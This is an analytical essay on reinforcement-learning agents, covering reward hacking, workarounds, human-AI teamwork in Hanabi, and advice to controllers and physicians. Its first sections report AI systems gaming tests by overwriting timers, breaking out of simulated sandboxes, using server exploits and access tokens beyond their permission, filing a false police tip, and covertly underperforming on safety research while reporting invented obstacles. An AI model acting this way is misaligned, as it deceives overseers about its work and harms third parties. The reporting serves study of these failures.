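Language-model agents that write code are easy to train by RL because a program can score their work automatically, but the agents can also exploit that scoring. In April 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found reward hacking in about 1–2% of its test cases with OpenAI's model o3, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI model to date* (2025). On one timed task, o3 replaced the computer's timing functions with its own code, which reported very short times. On another, it found the correct answer that the test program had already calculated and returned it as its own work. METR tested a finished model, so its results show that o3 hacks rewards but only suggest that RL caused this behaviour.

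RL doesn't always teach a model to cheat, even when cheating would earn reward. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI describes trying to produce reward hacking by training small open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on coding tasks. The models learned it very slowly or not at all unless prompted to look for hacks. This is probably because RL can strengthen only behaviour that a model already tries occasionally, and small models almost never find an exploit. If so, reward hacking may become a bigger problem as models become more capable.

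The texts a model is trained on can also affect how often it hacks its reward. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it. The models then hacked more or less often, depending on the texts. So when a developer catches a model cheating, a faulty reward may not be the whole explanation.

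### What cheating in training does elsewhere

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes reward hacking in the company's own training. In February 2026, during RL on the model Mythos Preview, staff noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had picked up from tasks that did. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version saved three days earlier, changed the tasks and resumed training. RL evidently caused both habits, because they appeared during the run and the earlier version didn't have them.

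By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments (tasks together with the programs that score them) faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found faults in over 10% of the environments, ranging from exploitable scores to tasks that didn't work. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms.

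To find out what such faults could lead to, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments it knew were hackable. It then tested the model on simulated tasks in which another language model made up the results of each action. The trained model broke out of its simulated test area and attacked simulated computers belonging to other organisations. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. Neither the model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved as much.

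The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that training on those environments caused the change. The public models had also been through a lot of RL, which suggests that hackable rewards caused the problem rather than RL itself, although those models differ in other ways too. The training was also an extreme case, since all 80 environments were hackable.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the researchers' own account, reports that the model appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. It also reports no sign that the model tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. These findings are reassuring about the model's aims but are a problem for testing, because a test without an obvious score would have missed its misbehaviour.

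Reward hacking may also explain real incidents, but this is less certain. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic hypothesises that flawed environments left in the training contributed. It also blames the tests, in which the models were wrongly told that they had no internet access.

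### Workarounds on real websites

Some agents outside these experiments have met the literal requirements of a task in ways that would be hard to excuse in an employee. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an OpenAI agent that had to list lakes above a certain size and cite a web page. It found the right lakes but couldn't provide the citation, so it posted its answer online and cited the post.

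In October 2026 Anthropic published a wider review, "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use". According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, most of the behaviour in the review was what the company calls persistence, where Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. In one case, a university's public analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview found a script on the university's server that would return any file. It used the script to read the script's own code, found a flaw in that code, and ran commands on the server to finish its calculation. In two other cases, Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens that websites give to every visitor to reach public data that normally costs money.

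Other cases look more like ordinary mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before submitting a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms, and it seems to have written the tip as sample text. The police system marked the tip as spam.

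Anthropic considers the practical effects minimal. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is also removing or repairing training environments that reward models for getting round restrictions. This makes RL a plausible cause of the workarounds, but nobody has shown that it caused any particular case. Asking the model wouldn't settle the question, because Anthropic cautions that a model's own explanations are not a reliable guide to its motives, according to the Russian report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026).

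### Doing less without saying so

OpenAI published "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" in November 2026, after its researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist when it helped with safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main result in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research, and about 16% when it looked like research on making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

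The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in more detail in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The two versions of each task had the same code and differed only in names, comments and documentation. OpenAI then removed different kinds of attempt to see what accounted for the six-point gap. The gap was 5 points without open refusals, and 4.7 without attempts where the model's written reasoning also included a decision to hold back help. It shrank to 0.75 only when OpenAI removed every attempt with even a passing ethical doubt. Doubt and poor work evidently occur together, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other, since both may be more common on the most questionable tasks.

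RL is a suspected cause because the gap grew from almost nothing to six points during it. IT之家 adds that, in certain tests, one of the graders used in RL rated covertly reduced help above both full help and open refusal. If the model learned from those ratings, its behaviour was reward hacking. But OpenAI also found a set of fine-tuning examples that made the model more likely to invent permission problems, and the gap disappeared when researchers subtracted the effect of those examples from the finished model. OpenAI could not establish that either RL or the fine-tuning examples caused the gap. Both may have contributed, if fine-tuning introduced a habit that RL then strengthened.

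People who have read the report disagree about what to call the behaviour. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" described the model as uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break rules, and saw little malice in that. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was holding back as part of a strategy.

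For a supervisor, the model's motive matters less than its failure to refuse openly. A researcher who gets an open refusal knows to look for help elsewhere, but one who gets poor work may conclude that the idea itself is bad. One project on detecting sabotage by AI models made no progress for days until the researcher switched to a different model. Telling Astra to be careful, which is the usual advice to a human assistant, widened the gap by half.

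### People game targets too

People also game targets. A clerk paid for each account opened may open accounts that customers don't need. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a deceptive model to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers it up, appearing as lawful as an honest colleague and more successful. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) compares reward hacking to passing an exam with a cheat sheet, though a model, unlike the student, need not intend to deceive.

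This objection is partly right. An unscrupulous programmer might also rewrite the tests, so a designer who asks how such a person would exploit a score could foresee that hack and perhaps even the lagoon example. Much reward hacking is therefore surprising only to someone who compares the agent to a conscientious person. The run to the corner in Invest is different, because no one would have predicted it from human motives.

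The usual explanation is that people have background norms that agents lack. Most people finish the race without being told to, and nearly everybody knows not to use sample text in a murder inquiry. Such norms can lead people to earn less reward, as they did in the game with the princess, but they also make people predictable. A lack of norms explains the boat's behaviour well, because the boat learned only from its score. It explains the behaviour of language models less well, because they are trained on a great deal of text about right and wrong, and Astra's problem seems to have involved misplaced ethical doubts.

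Scale is a clearer difference. If one clerk in a hundred cheats, the other 99 work normally and may report the culprit, whereas every copy of a policy has the same habits. An agent that cheats on 1% of tasks and handles 50,000 a day will cheat about 500 times a day. Having a second copy check the first may not help, because it may miss the same problems. The speed of training makes this worse. An agent in training can try far more ways of earning a reward than any clerk would think of, and Anthropic's staff could not check training environments as fast as the company produced them.

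Whether an agent's cheating is harder to detect than a person's depends on who is looking. Anthropic took from July 18 to September 28 to discover the false police tip. Astra's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of those sessions as misbehaviour. Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning may only teach it to leave such things out. But developers have tools that no employer has. They can give the same model two versions of a task that differ only in wording, repeat this many times, and measure a six-point gap. They can also return a model to the state it was in three days ago. An outside customer who receives only the finished work can do little of this.

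Agents are more likely to exceed their limits when a task is impossible or a tool has stopped working, so Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm beforehand that each task can be solved. For the same reason, a supervisor could check most carefully when an agent reports success on something that should have failed. But what people learn about one model may not apply to the next. In an OpenAI test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. However, Astra quietly did less on safety research, which Sol had not done, so someone who had learned to watch Sol for overreach could have missed it.

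## Effective actions that look like mistakes to a teammate

Checking an agent whenever it does something odd has a drawback, because some of its good actions also look wrong. The best-known example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

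Google estimated that a person would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing Move 37. It gave the same estimate for move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee played and which led to his only win. A very rare move can therefore be very good, whoever plays it, but it can also be a mistake, like KataGo's habit of giving away two stones for no benefit. An observer who knows only that a move is unusual can't tell whether it is good or bad.

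AlphaGo's Move 37 worked without anyone having to understand it, because AlphaGo chose all the later moves on its side and could follow up on the move itself. An agent with a human partner often can't carry out its plan alone, because the plan may depend on what the partner does next. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose researchers have tested people's reactions to AI teammates, suggests that people may praise a strange move by an opponent but are less likely to welcome one from a teammate.

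### How self-play produces private conventions

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In the two-player version, the deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the players try to build one pile of each colour in ascending order. Each player can see the partner's five cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. Discarding a card restores a token. The players lose a life each time they play a wrong card, and the game ends if they lose three. The score is the number of cards played correctly, up to 25.

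Hints are scarce, so good players infer more from them than their literal content. For instance, when people point out a single card, they usually mean that their partner can play it.

Self-play can give a hint a meaning that no outsider would guess. Early in training, one copy of the agent may happen to discard its fifth card after its partner points out a colour. If that card was worthless, the discard helps the team, and the algorithm makes the same response slightly more likely. A colour hint then becomes useful whenever the partner's fifth card is worthless. Both players are copies of one network, so they learn each change at the same time. After enough games, a colour hint means "discard your fifth card".

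*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues) reports that some learned agents use colour hints this way. A person who receives such a hint will probably focus on the cards it points out, and may play one of them and lose a life. The agent may also respond to a person's ordinary colour hint by discarding an unrelated card.

The reward doesn't favour one code for signalling to a teammate over others that work equally well. Suppose training settles ten such choices at random, with two equally good options for each. Two separately trained agents will then agree on all ten only once in 1,024 times, though each can play very well with a copy of itself. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that, for two RL algorithms, pairs of agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero.

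In 2021, Siu and colleagues collected published scores for many Hanabi programs. The scores come from experiments run under different conditions, so small differences between them mean little.

| Program | With a copy of itself | With an unfamiliar program | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (learned) | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
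| Intentional AI (hand-written) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The agents were also trained to predict whether they could play or safely discard each of their cards. This extra task made separately trained agents far more compatible with one another, but they remained poor partners for people.

Other-Play goes further by shuffling the colours between the two players during training, so a code such as "red means discard" stops working. Shuffling doesn't prevent a code in which a hint of any colour means "discard", which may be why some Other-Play agents still use one. Intentional AI, a hand-written agent based on principles of human conversation, did better with people than with copies of itself.

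### Similar scores, different opinions

In a 2021 experiment, Siu and colleagues asked 29 people to play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a hand-written program that follows common human conventions. Participants did not know which was which. The researchers expected people to do better with Other-Play and prefer it, because its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

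The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. On average, they trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better player. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news article says that all 29 participants preferred SmartBot, but the paper reports only a significant preference across the group.

Three participants who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play still preferred SmartBot as strongly as the questionnaire allowed. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Some participants had given up on cooperating with Other-Play. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

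The scores measure how well the pair played, not the agent alone, so what looks like under-trust may not be. A participant may have been right that Other-Play ignored their hints, even if its other moves made up for the loss. The experiment also doesn't show that the two programs were equally good partners. One person's totals with the two differed by 57 points, so an experiment with 29 people could easily have missed a moderate difference.

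The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced gave Other-Play much lower ratings than the ten novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts make decisions by recognising familiar situations, which is harder when a partner's moves make no sense to them. If so, experts may need more strategic conformance than beginners do, meaning a closer match between the system's way of solving a problem and their own.

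### A larger test with eight agents

The same laboratory later ran a much larger experiment, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). Each of 241 people played four games with one agent and four with another, both chosen at random from a set of eight. The experimenters treated the first game with each agent as practice. Participants earned five dollars plus a dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a reason to care how well the team did.

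Of the eight agents, RandomBot chose legal moves at random, and SmartBot and HolmesBot were hand-written. The other five were learned: Other-Play, the related agent Any-Play, and three versions of an off-belief agent. After each set of four games, participants rated the agent on things such as teamwork, trust, predictability and how well they understood its intentions. The researchers combined six of these answers into a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

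The team's score predicted this rating only weakly. The correlation was 0.35 with RandomBot included and 0.20 without it, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings among the seven agents that played to win. The researchers also tested measures they could calculate from games between programs, before anyone had played with the agent.

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating, without RandomBot |
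|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.20 |
| Agent's score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Agent's score with separately trained versions of itself | 0.23 |
| Agent's score with other programs | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| How often it played a card it knew it could play | 0.17 |
| How often it discarded a card it knew it could play | −0.20 |
| How often it played a card it knew it couldn't play | 0.06 (not significant) |

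How well an agent played with unfamiliar programs did not predict whether people would like it. Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest average scores with these programs, about 16 points, but people gave them low ratings.

The other correlations depend on differences among only seven agents, because each agent has a single value for every measure except the first. People rated the off-belief agents among the best, so anything that sets those agents apart will correlate with the ratings. Those agents also had the most varied actions of the seven. People may like variety, or they may like off-belief agents for some other reason.

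### Moves that people called questionable

Discarding a card that the hints have already shown to be playable is an obvious waste, and agents that did this more often had lower ratings. On the fitted line, the rating falls by nine points for every extra percentage point of such discards. That figure extrapolates beyond the data, because in games between programs no agent except RandomBot made these discards in more than about 0.5% of its moves. Over the range that the seven agents covered, the line falls by about 4.5 points out of 35. SmartBot and HolmesBot, the hand-written programs, made these discards most often, so this mistake isn't typical of learned agents.

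Participants could also press a button whenever they thought their partner's last move was questionable. The experimenters deliberately gave no examples of questionable moves. In 13% of button presses after a discard, the agent had discarded a card it had enough information to identify as playable. In 43% of presses after a card was played, the agent had enough information to identify the card as unplayable.

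People evidently notice these errors, which are rare in play between programs. But 87% of the discards they objected to were not errors of this kind. The clicks don't show whether each of those discards was bad for reasons that took longer to appear or was a good move that the person didn't understand.

Siu and colleagues expect people to prefer teammates that avoid moves that look wasteful in the short term, even if those moves pay off later. They cite AlphaGo's Move 37 as an example. They suggest training these moves out of the agent or warning its partners about them in advance. Training them out would make the agent easier to work with, but would also stop it from using good ideas that its partners can't yet recognise.

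### Learned agents that people liked

Off-belief training avoids private codes by controlling what the agent can assume about its partner. At the first level, the agent relies only on the cards and the literal content of the hints, so it takes "these two cards are blue" to mean only that. At each later level, it learns to play with a partner from the level below. The agent can still learn to read extra meaning into a hint, but it builds that meaning from the literal one, so a person has some chance of working it out.

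The fourth-level agent averaged 24.2 points with a copy of itself, the highest of all eight, and people rated the off-belief agents among their best partners. Therefore, neither RL itself nor a very high level of skill was the obstacle. The trouble with the earlier agents came from training that rewarded them for understanding their own copies and did nothing to keep their signals understandable to anyone else.

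The larger experiment also weakens one part of the 2021 result, because its participants rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly, while the earlier participants had strongly preferred SmartBot. The mix of participants may explain the difference. Most people in the first experiment considered themselves experienced, and the novices among them rated the two programs about equally. The later experiment recruited mainly general volunteers around Cambridge, Massachusetts, who probably included fewer Hanabi experts.

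Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues tested two new questionnaires about cooperation in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (April 2026). They asked 94 students to play two games of Hanabi each with another person, a hand-written program called Piers and an RL agent called Rainbow. They expected the human partner to get the highest ratings and Rainbow the lowest, and they report that both questionnaires distinguished between better and worse partners.

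Rainbow had learned by playing with Piers rather than with copies of itself, so self-play can't explain a poor rating for it. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) had already found in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* that most such agents play well only with partners they met in training, although training with one particular partner produced a much more general policy. Too narrow a choice of partners can therefore have much the same effect as self-play. The students also learned whether each partner was a person or a program before they filled in the questionnaires. This may have affected how they compared the human with the programs, but it can't explain a difference between Piers and Rainbow.

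### Charging the agent for unusual actions

Off-belief training uses no human data. Designers who do have records of human play can instead train a model of it and penalise the agent for straying from that model. The agent then maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(a)}$$

$\pi(a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$, $Q(a)$ is the return it expects afterwards, and $\pi_{\text{human}}(a)$ is the probability that a person would take that action. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the agent acts exactly like the human model and grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely take. The designers choose $\lambda$, which sets how much return the agent will give up to stay close to human behaviour.

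At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain. This means that $Q(a) - \lambda \ln(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{human}}(a))$ has the same value for every action. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{human}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The agent takes the probability that a human would choose each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's value. If people choose a worthless action 90% of the time and an action worth 1 the other 10%, the agent will choose the better action more than 10% of the time.

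| | Usual human action | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| Human probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value | 0 | 1 |
| Weight at λ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × e = 0.27 |
| **Agent's probability at λ = 1** | **77%** | **23%** |
| Weight at λ = 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 × e⁵ = 14.84 |
| **Agent's probability at λ = 0.2** | **6%** | **94%** |

With the larger penalty, the agent mostly repeats the human mistake. With the smaller penalty, it nearly always takes the better action, but this surprises a partner who expects the usual one.

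An agent under such a penalty would rarely play Move 37. Suppose $Q$ is the chance of winning, and all the other moves count as a single alternative with a human probability of 9,999 in 10,000. At λ = 0.2, the agent would choose Move 37 only 1.5% of the time, even if it turned a certain loss into a certain win. For the agent to choose it half the time, the move's chance of winning would have to exceed the alternative's by λ ln 9,999, or about 9.2λ, which is nine percentage points when λ is 0.01.

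A small penalty lets the agent surprise its partner when the benefit is large, as with an occasional brilliant move, and discourages surprises that gain little, such as a pointless private code. But the agent can never take an action to which the human model assigns zero probability, however good the action is. The method also depends on having a model of the right people, since an action that is routine for an expert may surprise a beginner.

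Developers have applied this method to Hanabi in an agent called piKL3. Siu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its developers had not released the model, so the largest study of Hanabi teammates has no data on how people would rate it.

### Complementing people instead of copying them

A model of human play can also serve as a training partner. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes Cyclone, a Hanabi agent that chooses moves by weighing twelve factors, such as the chance that a card is playable. Kantack first adjusted the weights until the agent chose the same action as one human player, Kantack, in 64% of 376 recorded decisions. A second version then learned weights that scored well with the first as its partner.

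The second version put more weight on discarding than the first, probably because it was better than its human-like partner at judging which cards to throw away. It also put over six times as much weight on its partner playing a good card. And it was less ready than a version trained by self-play to assume that a card its partner had singled out was playable, because people sometimes single out cards that aren't.

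In a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 21 people played two games of Hanabi with each of seven agents. Cyclone won with an average score of 16.5, about four points ahead of an off-belief agent. Kantack cites an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website. That benchmark is rough, because *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that people playing online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

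The contest judged agents only by their scores, so it doesn't show whether people liked or trusted Cyclone. It does suggest that an agent can be a good partner by allowing for human habits without sharing them, since a person who discards the wrong cards gains little from a teammate who makes the same mistake.

### Building actions out of human movements

Guo and colleagues used a stricter method, Macro Action Quantization (MAQ), to train robot hands to open doors and hammer nails. MAQ removes most unusual actions from the agent's options, whereas a penalty only discourages them.

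The method starts with 25 human demonstrations of each task and sets aside a tenth of them for testing. A program cuts the rest into overlapping sequences, each nine actions long in the best-performing version. One neural network compresses each sequence and its starting state into a short list of numbers. The program replaces that list with the nearest entry in a small "codebook", and a second network learns to turn the entry back into the original movement. The RL agent then chooses only codebook entries. The second network turns the chosen entry into nine actions suited to the current state, the hand carries them all out, and the agent chooses again.

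Evaluators watching videos mistook the RLPD agent for the human in 39% of trials with MAQ, up from 24% without it. With MAQ, the door-opening agent held the handle firmly, turned it and pulled.

Luqman and colleagues later developed HiMAQ, which adds a second level to the codebook. For the RLPD agent, it stores 64 detailed movements and groups them into 16 broader ones. In a new test with 22 evaluators, the HiMAQ version passed as human in 43% of trials and the MAQ version in 37%. Each evaluator judged 24 pairs of videos covering ten agents, or about 53 trials per agent if each agent appeared equally often. The margin of error on each figure is then about 13 percentage points, so the six-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

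The test also used only the agents' best attempts. The researchers recorded 25 attempts by each agent at each task, ranked them by success and human-likeness, and drew the clips from the top five. The human clips had problems too, because the demonstrators had controlled the simulated hand remotely. One evaluator judged that a human clip did not show a human because the hand overshot its target twice.

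HiMAQ helped the weaker IQL agent most, raising its average success rate to 68% from 39% under MAQ. That equals the unrestricted RLPD agent's rate, though IQL had an additional stage of training. All these results come from simulation, and neither team has tested the method on a physical robot.

### What human-likeness offers a partner

The usual argument for human-like agents is that people can predict them more easily. Guo and colleagues say that human-like movement could make robots that work alongside people safer and more trusted, but their evaluators only judged which video looked human. They didn't have to predict where the hand would go next, share a task with it or decide whether to rely on it. A direct test of predictability would be to stop each video halfway and ask people to guess the rest of the movement.

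Human-like movement could create a danger that the videos don't show. An agent that commits to nine actions at a time moves smoothly, but it can't choose a new movement until it finishes the current one. A bystander who sees an arm move like a person's may expect it to stop when someone reaches in front of it, as a person's arm would.

Measurements of the agents' movements confirm that looking human is a poor sign of competence. Guo and colleagues scored how closely each agent's actions followed the human demonstrations, on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and people compared with one another get 1. The results for four agents on the hammering task were as follows.

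| Agent | Similarity to human actions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| RLPD, unrestricted | 0.37 | 100% |
| RLPD with MAQ | 0.94 | 56% |
| IQL with MAQ | 0.92 | 0% |
| IQL with HiMAQ | 0.94 | 87% |

The two IQL agents were almost equally humanlike in their movements, but one never completed the task and the other usually did. Similarly, when Luqman and colleagues changed the size of HiMAQ's codebook, the IQL agent's success at hammering rose from 27% to 87%, while the average measures of human-likeness hardly changed.

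The Hanabi results suggest that agents should choose actions a partner can interpret, even if a person would not have chosen them. Off-belief agents earned good ratings without any human data, and Cyclone worked well with people partly by doing things people tended not to do. This narrows the central argument about unfamiliar behaviour, because a partner can cope with an unfamiliar action if its meaning is clear.

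The harm done by an action that looks like a mistake depends on who has to act next. If an agent can finish a plan alone, as AlphaGo could, a surprising action may do no harm beyond lowering an observer's confidence. If a person has to complete the plan, the designers should account for that person's likely misunderstanding when they value the action. A discard that would be excellent when the agent plays with a copy of itself may be a bad move with a human partner. Training with realistic models of people includes the effect of such misunderstandings in the agent's score, which self-play leaves out.

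## When advice departs from expert practice: air traffic control and intensive care

An air traffic controller or a physician can refuse strange advice, whereas a Hanabi player cannot refuse a partner's strange move. Knowing when to refuse is hard because advice that would improve an expert's decision and advice that would worsen it both differ from what the expert would have done. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system's recommendations lead to better results on average but are sometimes worse, and users get nothing to help them tell which is which.

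Suppose an adviser and a physician agree on 70 of 100 decisions. In the other 30, the adviser's choice is better 20 times and worse, by the same amount, 10 times. Compared with never following the advice, always following it improves 10 decisions on net, and following it only when it is better improves 20. Which advice physicians accept when they disagree with the adviser therefore matters more than how often they accept it.

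### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

When two aircraft are converging, a controller usually tells one of them to turn or change height. There is often more than one safe way to do this, and controllers have their own preferences. A system with high strategic conformance would choose the solutions they prefer. *Strategic Conformance* (2017), a thesis on the idea, predicts that automation will take over much of controllers' hands-on work and that they will supervise it instead, which would make their willingness to accept its decisions more important.

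The MUFASA project tested whether familiar advice is more acceptable. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, asked 16 professional controllers to respond to suggestions that appeared to come from an automated system. In fact, some were disguised replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the others were replays of a colleague's. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

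But controllers also rejected their own solutions in 61 of 256 cases (23.8%), according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page about the follow-up project. The page suggests this may be because controllers solve the same problem differently on different days, or because they dislike advice from any source, including a colleague.

Later evidence supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. In another project, controllers solved the same conflicts six times each, and most of them varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how far apart they kept the two aircraft. Either way, a rejection is weak evidence that the advice was bad. If controllers reject about a quarter of their own solutions, rejecting a machine's advice at a similar rate would not show that they distrust the machine.

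*Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) reports a smaller experiment, in which nine trainee controllers accepted matching advice more often than other advice. The margin was similar to that in earlier studies but was not statistically significant. With nine people, a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

### Advice from machine learning

The MAHALO project replaced the replays with advice that was partly machine-learned. Westin, Borst and colleagues ran simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32 (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and suggested a new heading for one aircraft when two were on course to meet.

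The suggestions came from three sources, and only the "optimised" advice came from RL. An agent using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state, tuned an existing formula that treats aircraft as if they repelled one another. The agent chose how far apart to keep the aircraft and how early to act, to keep them safely separated while adding little to their routes. The "group" advice came from a neural network trained by supervised learning on the controllers' own solutions. The researchers had also planned to train a network for each controller but had too little data, so they built the "personal" advice from patterns they found in each controller's solutions.

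Controllers could accept a suggestion, adjust it or replace it. The table shows how much they changed the distance between the two aircraft, in nautical miles, in one of the two traffic situations. A smaller change means the advice was closer to what the controller wanted.

| | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the optimised advice aimed for | 6.6 | 10.7 |
| Average change to personal advice | 1.62 | 0.70 |
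| Average change to group advice | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| Average change to optimised advice | 0.54 | 2.02 |

In Italy, controllers changed the RL advice least and rated it as more like their own solutions than the advice constructed to match those solutions. In Sweden, they changed it most, though the pairwise differences in this situation were not significant. In the other Swedish situation, they changed the RL advice significantly more than either alternative.

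The same RL method produced both welcome and unwelcome advice. The researchers had given the agent different options in the two countries. In Italy, it acted early and kept the aircraft fairly close together, while in Sweden it acted late and kept them further apart. The personalised advice was also unreliable, because the researchers had only six solutions per situation to work from and most controllers weren't consistent.

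Westin and colleagues found that controllers' preferred distance between aircraft explained their reactions to the advice better than its source did. Controllers whose usual distance was close to that of the optimised advice tended to accept it more readily and change it less. However, the researchers made this comparison after noticing that the preferences fell into two clusters, and each group had only seven or nine people. They also tested many measures, and one result went the other way, so the finding needs a new test.

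The researchers also varied how much the display showed about the advice. The simplest version showed only a line for the new heading, the next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the fullest added a sentence that included the intended distance. More information had no overall effect, though agreement tended to be lower. One likely reason is that controllers who can see the intended distance can tell it isn't the one they would have chosen.

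Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the MAHALO project's results into guidelines. They recommend personalised advice but warn that a system that merely copies its user could make air traffic less efficient. They say the system should look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where feasible, and explain when it departs from those preferences. They also conclude that highly personalised systems with little transparency brought the most benefit, a stronger claim than the project's mixed results support.

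MAHALO measured how controllers reacted to advice, not whether accepting it improved the traffic. Matching advice to a controller's habits (conformance) would raise acceptance of bad habits as well as good ones. This is less serious in air traffic than in medicine, because a computer can project the paths of two aircraft and check that both the controller's solution and the system's keep them apart, whereas a physician deciding on a dose has no such check. Much of the disagreement in air traffic is therefore about margins and preferences.

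### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. Physicians treat it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about the doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used RL to learn doses from hospital records. Their system, the AI Clinician, learned only from what physicians had already done, without trying any doses itself.

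The records covered 17,083 admissions to the intensive-care units of a Boston teaching hospital. Komorowski and colleagues took 48 measurements for each patient, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and divided up to 72 hours of treatment into four-hour steps. An algorithm sorted the patients' conditions at each step into 750 groups, which became the states. Each action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions.

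The researchers counted how often each action in each state led to each possible next state. As a precaution, they left out any transition that appeared fewer than five times in the records. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with a discount factor of 0.99. They calculated the policy with the highest expected return.

The original AI Clinician does not use deep RL. Its policy is a table of 750 states that anyone can read, but the table doesn't give a medical reason for the recommended dose. The recommendation depends on what happened to earlier patients whom the algorithm put in the same group, and a physician may not consider those patients similar. A physician can therefore read the policy and still be unsure whether to follow it.

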